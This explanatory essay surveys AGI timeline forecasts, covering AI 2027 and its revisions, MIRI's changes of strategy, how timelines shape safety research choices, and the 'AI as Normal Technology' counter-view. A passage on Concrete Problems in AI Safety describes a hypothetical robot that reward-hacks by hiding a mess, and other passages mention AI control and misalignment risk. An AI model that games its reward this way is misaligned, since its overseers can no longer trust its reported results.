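Many readers took the title AI 2027 to mean that the team expected AGI in 2027. In a note added to the scenario on 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their modal year when they published it and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A modal year can come before the median. For example, a forecaster might think AGI cannot arrive before 2027 and give the following chances for the next four years.

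| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, the first year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly call a scenario "AI 2027" and still think there was an 80% chance that 2027 would pass without AGI.

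If 2027 passed without AGI, the forecast would move later even with no other news, because the chances for the remaining years would have to be divided by 0.8. They would become about 19% for 2028, 15% for 2029 and 12.5% for 2030, which add up to only 46%. If the forecaster had originally given 2031 an 8% chance, the new median would be 2031. Anyone who took the title "AI 2027" literally would think the prediction had failed and been postponed, although the forecaster had expected 2027 to pass without AGI.

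In a reply to critics, the AI Futures Project explained why a detailed story tends to predict AGI too early. A market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest could each delay AGI. If each has a 30% chance, the most probable story leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI 2027 team's timelines lengthened during 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own, more cautious estimate to the project, tracks the changes in its *AI 2027 Update*. The estimates are for when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2029 that year, which he attributed to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than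 he had expected. By January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032, close to FutureSearch's.

Gary Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, took the change as an admission of failure. *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said it had served as marketing for companies that wanted investors to believe AGI was near. Marcus argued that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a myth. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled.

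If Marcus described Krishnan's reaction correctly, the scenario had reached a second senior person in the administration and then lost credibility with him more than a year before the end of 2027. This was partly unfair, because the team had said within weeks of publication that their median was later than their modal year. But they had also chosen to put the modal year in the title, when a vaguer title would have been safer, though probably less memorable.

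Marcus's broader claim about national policy is weaker evidence of influence. He based it on similarities between the scenario and Washington's talking points, and on his belief that the White House was influenced by podcasts that had hosted the team. Officials could have picked up the same points from Aschenbrenner or from AI companies, whose leaders were also predicting AGI within a few years.

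In 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the original date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new median forecasts for the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
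|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder must be able to complete from three years to one. FutureSearch, which had found the original scenario far-fetched, moved its median from 2032 to 2031.

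In August the team added a simpler method that resembles Kurzweil's. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers work twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The team also derived a faster rate from surveys of Anthropic's employees, which relied on their impressions of their own productivity. If the gain doubled at that rate, every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

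The medians of the August forecasts also don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would exist by October 2070. All these dates were based on the assumption that companies would develop AI as fast as technically possible.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, with an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup this large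 less than a 4% chance by November.

The update reported that the whole team now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term meant AI so good at research that a company would do better with it alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The team gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Marcus had treated the earlier lengthening of timelines as final, but it reversed within about a year. However, the new date depended heavily on one report, and the team warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

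This time Lifland and colleagues explicitly called for an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They shared Aschenbrenner's fear that China could steal the methods behind the most advanced systems, and perhaps the systems themselves. He had concluded that the United States should protect its lead and use it, but they concluded that companies should not build such systems yet, because the companies were not on course to control them and a stolen system would spread the danger. The two sides agree closely about when such systems will arrive and how weak security is, but disagree about whether anyone can solve the control problem while racing.

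### Fear, burnout and a test in 2028

Expecting advanced AI soon can change how people live, even if they don't change jobs. Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2024 that the next five years "might be the last few years that I work". *Consider chilling out in 2028* was posted in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, by someone who had been a member of that community since 2011. The post describes hearing others ask whether it was ethical to have children, or whether there was any point in saving for retirement.

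The writer proposed that people "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the world in 2028 felt much as it did in 2025, rather than stop worrying at once. The writer thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into giving money, joining the research or frightening others. Frightening people makes sense in a burning house, where everyone must act within minutes, but much less sense in a house that is sinking over decades, because people cannot stay alarmed for that long without exhausting themselves. The writer had seen burnout, deceit and contempt for outsiders, and thought fear had contributed to them.

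In a much more speculative part of the post, the writer suggests that some people project early childhood trauma onto the world and find a sense of doom that fits it, but admits that this would be hard to disprove. The argument about burnout doesn't depend on it. Both arguments come from one person's observations of one community, so they don't show how common such distress is.

The first reply objected to the year. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would give them little evidence either way. The commenter estimated that the proposed test made no sense under about 80% of registered predictions. The exchange shows how an unusually early forecast can come to represent a whole field. People who expected AGI in the 2030s risked losing credibility if a forecast they had not made turned out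 to be wrong.

*You will be OK*, another post for the same forum, tried to reassure young readers. Its writer clarified in an addendum of 1 January 2026 that this was not a guarantee. The writer thought AI would most likely improve most people's lives enormously, and that young readers who looked after their health and did not panic were well placed to do well. This reassurance depends more on a belief about how AI will turn out than on when it will arrive, so a reader could accept it and still expect AI to arrive in 2027.

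In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after the November 2026 update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people expected full superintelligence that year. He argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or if it fails when the crucial events come later. For a student or a safety organisation, this would mean doing something useful soon without staking all their money, health or reputation on one year.

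The November forecast makes 2028 a better test of the scenario team's predictions than it was when the LessWrong post appeared. In April 2025, an uneventful 2027 was the more likely outcome even by the team's medians. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2028. If none appears, that would count against the forecast unless companies had deliberately slowed down, which the team is asking them to do. The LessWrong writer had foreseen that if the predicted events did not happen, believers could say the warning had prevented them.

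## How expected dates changed which safety problems were studied

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can affect which problems safety researchers choose, as well as whether they enter the field. Even an excellent ten-year project may finish too late to help if AGI arrives sooner.

### A choice between two projects

Suppose a researcher has to choose between project A, which is worth 1 and takes two years, and project B, which is worth 3 and takes eight. Assume for now that work finished after AGI arrives is worth nothing, so a project's expected value is its worth multiplied by the chance that AGI takes longer than the project. If there is a 90% chance that AGI takes more than two years, A's expected value is 0.9. B's is 3*s*, where *s* is the chance that AGI takes more than eight years, so B is better only if *s* is above 30%.

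A small change in the forecast may reverse this choice even when a larger one would not. Someone whose *s* falls from 33% to 27% should switch from B to A, but someone whose *s* falls from 80% to 40% should still choose B.

AI may also speed up the longer project, B. If AI tools double its pace after the fourth year, the remaining four years of work take two. The researcher then needs AGI to be more than six years away, which is more likely than it being more than eight years away.

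Late work can also have some value. If a project finished after AGI keeps a fifth of its value, A is worth 0.92 and B is worth 0.6 + 2.4*s*, so B is better whenever *s* is above about 13%. If it keeps a third, B is better whenever AGI arrives. Even an unfinished theory might help, because AI systems that take over safety research could continue it. Without that starting point, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study.

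A shorter timeline can change the choice between two safety projects even when both take equally long. Research on current systems is more valuable if developers build AGI within three years, because AGI would then probably resemble those systems, whereas AGI built in thirty years may work quite differently.

### MIRI's changes of plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded as the Singularity Institute, has changed its plans several times and published its reasons. From 2013 it focused on the mathematical theory of agents, which it called agent foundations. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. Simple models instead treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player looking at a board. One of MIRI's main results, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities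 to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions first and did not expect such results to provide a design for safe AI. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to reach the Moon before anyone understood Newton's mechanics. Much like project B, this work was slow but could bring large benefits. In 2016 MIRI added an agenda on advanced machine learning. Taylor (2016) set out its eight research areas and required solutions to work on systems far more capable than existing ones.

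In April 2017 MIRI gave shorter timelines as a reason for changing its priorities. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* said senior staff had concluded that AGI was likely to come sooner than they had thought, partly because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten top Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI wrote that "shorter timelines change what research paths are likely to pay out" before AGI, and that they made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

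But the forecast had changed only modestly. MIRI's researchers still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035, then 18 years away. In the example above, a timeline that long would strongly favour project B. MIRI wrote that it had already been moving in this direction for other reasons. Later that year, it recalled that since 2015 it had been interested in exploring several research programmes once it could support a larger team. The new forecast seems to have sped up a change that was already under way.

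The new work involved building software to test ideas, so MIRI could use engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that "haste is essential" and that many staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning. MIRI now considered AGI based on current methods more likely, but it responded by looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, rather than by studying existing systems. It thought an AGI built on such methods would be too opaque to align.

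MIRI's timelines also affected what it published. In 2017 it decided to keep its exploratory research private for a time, partly because publishing it might bring AGI closer, and by 2018 it kept most new research private by default. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how good this work was.

By December 2020 Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", though he was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the work. He attributed the loss of hope partly to a sense of "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be". He did not report that the forecast had changed, only that progress had been too slow for it. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 might have judged the same progress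 sufficient and continued the project.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, compared with a budget of $1.75 million in 2016, so lack of money was not the problem. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million of MIRI's support in 2020. MIRI's researchers also kept working on agent foundations.

### From research to public warning

In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It explained in its January 2024 strategy update that it had lost hope of finding a technical solution in time and gained some hope of persuading the public. Its staff already had short timelines, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected. Officials and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to AI development was the most visited page on TIME's website for a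 week.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes MIRI as "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. A month later, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

MIRI's leaders gave up on such work mainly because they doubted that it would succeed. The forecast alone does not explain the decision. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median was nine years away. On that forecast, an eight-year project would have had roughly an even chance of finishing in time, well above the 30% that project B needs.

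Some people thought MIRI was making a mistake. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, expected research to be its greater strength in the medium to long term, especially technical work that could support safety standards. A commenter on the update argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, often starting from similar assumptions, so their failure was little evidence about whether the problem could be solved. The commenter compared them to physicists who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it.

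In June 2024 the agent foundations team left MIRI. MIRI explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic that such work would produce "significant results within the relevant timeframes". That explanation is the closest MIRI came to applying the calculation above. MIRI said that it and the team had parted ways, but Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

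One reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop research that a pause would give people time to finish. If governments stopped AI development, *s* would rise and project B would look better again. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations in particular.

MIRI has continued its public campaign. *The Problem* (2024) says MIRI's staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in a retrospective of the same name that a member of Congress held up the book in the chamber. MIRI still does research, but much of it now concerns governance.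 *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists six new papers by MIRI's Technical Governance Team alongside interviews and a Fox News segment.

### The bet on systems like today's

Other researchers had decided by 2016 to study the kind of AI that already existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five practical problems that could cause accidents in machine learning systems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

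- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because nobody told it to protect the furniture.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on not seeing any dirt.
- **Scalable supervision:** people cannot check every room, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it behaves well in the office where it learned to clean and dangerously in a factory.

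Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky on his 2016 timeline estimate, wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Paul Christiano and two others. But the paper's summary justifies the research by its relevance to modern AI and gives no date for AGI, so a reader could accept the agenda without expecting AGI soon.

Christiano relied more explicitly on dates. In November 2016 he argued that alignment researchers should focus mainly on "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build by extending existing methods, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the probability that this was possible above 10%. If it was, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

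As he described the problem, researchers knew how to train a system to maximise a number but not how to make it do what people wanted. A powerful system trained to maximise a company's profit, for example, might sell better products, but it might also manipulate governments. Nobody could write a program that reliably prevented this, and researchers would not learn how just by building more capable AI.

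Christiano thought researchers could start at once without knowing the details of future systems. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being right, knowing the right one in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient. He also thought the work would be partly useful even if new ideas were needed, since AGI would probably still use many existing techniques. He guessed that an hour of alignment research might be ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years, because extra work usually does more good when less has already been done. Prosaic AGI was also more likely in that case, which further strengthened his argument.

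Christiano and some researchers at MIRI both expected that an early AGI would probably resemble existing machine learning. The MIRI researchers thought that aligning such a prosaic AGI was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that they could not be confident of this, because they would have to rule out every possible solution. If they were right, strong evidence for it would still be valuable, since it would give AI developers a reason to coordinate or try another approach.

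Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). In 2023 OpenAI started a "Superalignment" team that aimed to solve the alignment problem in four years, a deadline that helped define the programme. It disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

By then, language models had become the natural choice of subject for many researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought language models deserved attention however likely that outcome was, because researchers could study them directly. The most popular research directions were interpretability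 (examining how a model works internally), tests of a model's behaviour, and governance.

Daniel Filan, one of the 17 interviewees, said people had recently expected general AI to look like AlphaGo because that was the breakthrough they were excited about. He warned that they might be making the same mistake with language models. Several interviewees criticised the field for relying too much on theoretical arguments, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond.

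### 55,794 conference papers

Published research also reflects the shift towards existing systems. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as being about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts, and assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects.

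| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Another 298 concerned adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it), which had been the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. Only 27, or about one in 86 safety papers, were about agent foundations, which had once been the main priority of one of the field's oldest organisations.

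These figures understate some kinds of research. They cover only papers that the conferences accepted and leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Agent foundations is probably undercounted more than most subjects, because its researchers often write for online forums and MIRI kept much of its own work private. AI control, the safe use of untrusted systems, has only nine papers, although it is a major interest of some safety organisations. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is also unclear, and the classification does not measure how much each paper would reduce serious risks.

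Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. The researchers also searched the full texts for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could get in full. Papers without a known link rose from four to 804, accounting for about 85% of the increase. The search missed roughly a tenth of the links, but correcting for that would not change the pattern.

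The count does not show why researchers chose these subjects. Some may have expected AGI soon, while others may have studied language models for the interesting problems, available data and good chance of publication. The largest proportional jump, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came in 2024. Researchers had submitted those papers before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June, so neither it nor *AI 2027* could have caused the jump.

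### Planning for the nearest dates or for many

Researchers who accept similar forecasts still disagree about how much of their work should assume that AGI will come within a few years. The argument for concentrating on near dates is that work may do more good if AGI comes early. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI before 2029 and thinks that an hour of work would do three times as much good if that happens. The early dates then get a weight of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, equal to the weight of all later dates together (0.75 × 1 = 0.75).

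*Timelines to what* uses this method to combine Ryan Greenblatt's view of how much each period should count in decisions with estimates of how much work in each period would help. It gives 44% of the weight to the years before 2029, 24% to 2029–2032, 19% to 2033–2036 and 13% to later years. The post concludes that a master's degree is usually no longer worthwhile, because it is better to start work now with less training. But it describes the arguments for giving early dates more weight and the arguments for giving them less as about equally good.

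William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the assumption behind such calculations in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They agree that planners should consider both the probability of each date and the good they could do if it came true, but they think people who favour early dates have overlooked important advantages of preparing for later ones. They also want planners to consider how good the future is likely to be in each case, as well as the chance of avoiding disaster. They call the note rough and are less confident in it than in their usual work.

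Toby Ord makes the fuller case for spreading effort across possible timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He argues that well-informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident in a narrow range. Planning only for the most likely few years would then ignore most of the possibilities.

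Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since planning it, publishing it and waiting for readers to act on it would take about that long, but by his estimate the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after allowing for timelines. He lists earning a doctorate, starting a new research field and training promising students among such options. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants for a mathematics institute and for Resolution are partly bets on such long-term work.

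Even an unusually early forecast can leave room for long projects. Ord quotes a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 37% chance that AI would not match top experts at virtually all mental tasks by January 2033, and a 24% chance that it would not do so by January 2037. An eight-year project begun in 2026 would finish between those dates, so project B would still be worth considering. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since shortened their forecasts sharply, which weakens the case for long projects.

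Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should prepare much more for early AGI. But he worries that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond preparing for it and be betting on it. He points out that by 2035 the leading companies, the politics of AI and the technology itself could all be different, so work that fits present conditions too closely might be useless. His examples of successful long projects, which include his book *The Precipice* and the growth of AI governance as a field, show that such work can succeed, but he already knew they had succeeded when he chose them.

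In a critical reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. Research on language models fits this argument if later systems still resemble them, but Filan doubted that they would. The commenter was most sympathetic to the objection that much more work should go into making a future with advanced AI better, and that this work may do more good if there is more time for it.

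Individuals may not need to settle this, because a field can divide the work. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and that high-school students should prepare for longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. Delaney also suggests measuring how much safety work assumes each range of dates. Without that measurement, it is hard to check Ord's worry that the field is betting too heavily on early AGI, which he says he is unsure about.

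## Counter-narratives about slow change and present harms

Safety researchers disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, but they mostly agree that it could cause a sudden catastrophe. Two counter-narratives challenge this view. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, however fast its abilities grow. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others argue that fear of a future catastrophe diverts money and attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, bad working conditions and surveillance. The two arguments don't depend on each other, and both differ from that of James Lighthill, who doubted in 1973 that the methods of the day would work on larger problems.

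### Four stages between a laboratory and the economy

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually. They divide this process into four stages.

1. **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
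2. **Innovation:** companies turn the method into products.
3. **Adoption:** people and firms decide to use the products.
4. **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a breakthrough in the first stage may take decades to affect the economy. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to rebuild them around production lines and then hire, train and organise workers differently.

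Products also take longer to develop when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing. A tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis did well in the company's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

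Narayanan and Kapoor think people use AI less than popular statistics suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Assuming AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

Gary Marcus criticized *AI 2027* mainly for its predicted date, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument for slow change would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

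### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of safety on a distinction between intelligence and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, although their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that AI alone will be much more capable. For example, they predict that it will not clearly outperform trained teams at forecasting elections.

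If they are right, people can keep control by limiting what AI systems can access, monitoring them and shutting them down when they misbehave. Much of the protection would lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences than a model that refuses.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They explain the term with the example of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements could show which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund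 research into whether the risk from misalignment is real.

For catastrophic risks in general, they recommend resilience, the ability to cope with surprises, over restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Restriction might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which worries them more. Wide access would help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but they admit it could release an uncontrollable system if they are wrong. Officials therefore can't easily compromise between the two views.

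*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims. One is that governments can give speculative risks a lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of an asteroid, but waiting to measure its path would be a mistake if measuring took eleven years and deflecting it took ten. Similarly, whether to start preparing for misalignment now depends on how long the preparations would take, as well as on whether research can settle the question.

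### Executives, lawyers and machine learning researchers

The essay reached people who make decisions about AI. Narayanan presented it at a World Bank conference in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, and gave a keynote on it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2026. The New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show introduced it as "extremely influential" in the episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, predicted that the essay's title could become a catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks".

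In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that people in charge of AI strategy at various companies told them they had already thought along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The original essay on AI as normal technology gave them a framework that supported their intuitions. By this account, the essay mostly made existing sceptics more confident. An invitation to speak at the World Bank is weaker evidence of influence on governments than a budget or regulation that cites the essay would be.

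Some readers liked a simpler argument than the one in the essay. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving, so a weak product should not have made their view more convincing. The word "normal" led people to expect stagnation, much as the title *AI 2027* led people to mistake a modal year for a median. The label has also annoyed critics of the industry. Watters objected to it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a university series on AI in education. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is much harder to understand than electricity or the internet.

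The narrative also comes with career advice. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the published version of the ICML keynote, Narayanan contrasted two responses to AI's progress. Someone who expects AI to replace nearly all human work within a few years may try to get rich first, as many in Silicon Valley have. Someone who expects AI to amplify what people can do should spend those years building skills. He warned that people who choose the first path and are wrong will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. Students who left university because they expected AGI took a similar gamble, though many of them wanted to work on safety.

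### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up, held a two-day workshop. People from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find few. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which listed eleven points of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo and two others from the *AI 2027* team were co-authors.

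The first two points depend on the definition of "strong AGI", which meant systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed and would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, which would slow its development, while the *AI 2027* team expected companies to build it much sooner by automating AI research.

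Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035.

Both sides also thought that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous. They wanted more research on alignment, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. A funder could therefore pay for much of this work without deciding which side's timeline was right. They disagreed more about how much depended on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor considered it one useful safeguard among several, but the *AI 2027* team expected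 the other safeguards to fail against systems much more capable than people.

### How the slow view fared in 2026

One shared expectation failed within a year. The joint article predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", but by the end of 2026 it had done so in mathematics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists a computer-checked AI proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams also notes that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

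In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that judgement look doubtful, though people still direct the research.

But mathematics is also where their theory would allow fast progress, because a computer can check a proof at once and a wrong proof injures nobody. The theory predicts slow change in hospitals, courts and factories, and the evidence there supports it better. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the years to 2026 described the technology well, but he conceded in a podcast discussion with one of the theory's two proponents that it was mostly wrong about the effects on society. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), remarks to a meeting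 of historians that November, describes the way people were taking up generative AI as so ordinary that it was boring. This is the speaker's impression, though, and a measurement of how much work AI does would be better evidence.

Narayanan has also become a little more cautious. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles to its influence lie outside the technology, but they added that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that nothing a company achieved in its lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

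Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, thinks its best arguments concern speed and scale. They give reasons to expect a slower and more uneven transformation, but don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. He concludes that sceptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that governments should give this possibility a lot of weight. A theory that predicts slow effects at any level of AI ability is also hard to refute until the effects become fast, and by then it would be late to prepare.

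### Stochastic parrots and the AI safety community

The argument about present harms is older than the current wave of timeline narratives. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues made an influential version of it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from text that nobody had examined properly, and produced fluent writing that readers would mistake for understanding. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. She says Google fired her, while the company says it accepted her resignation.

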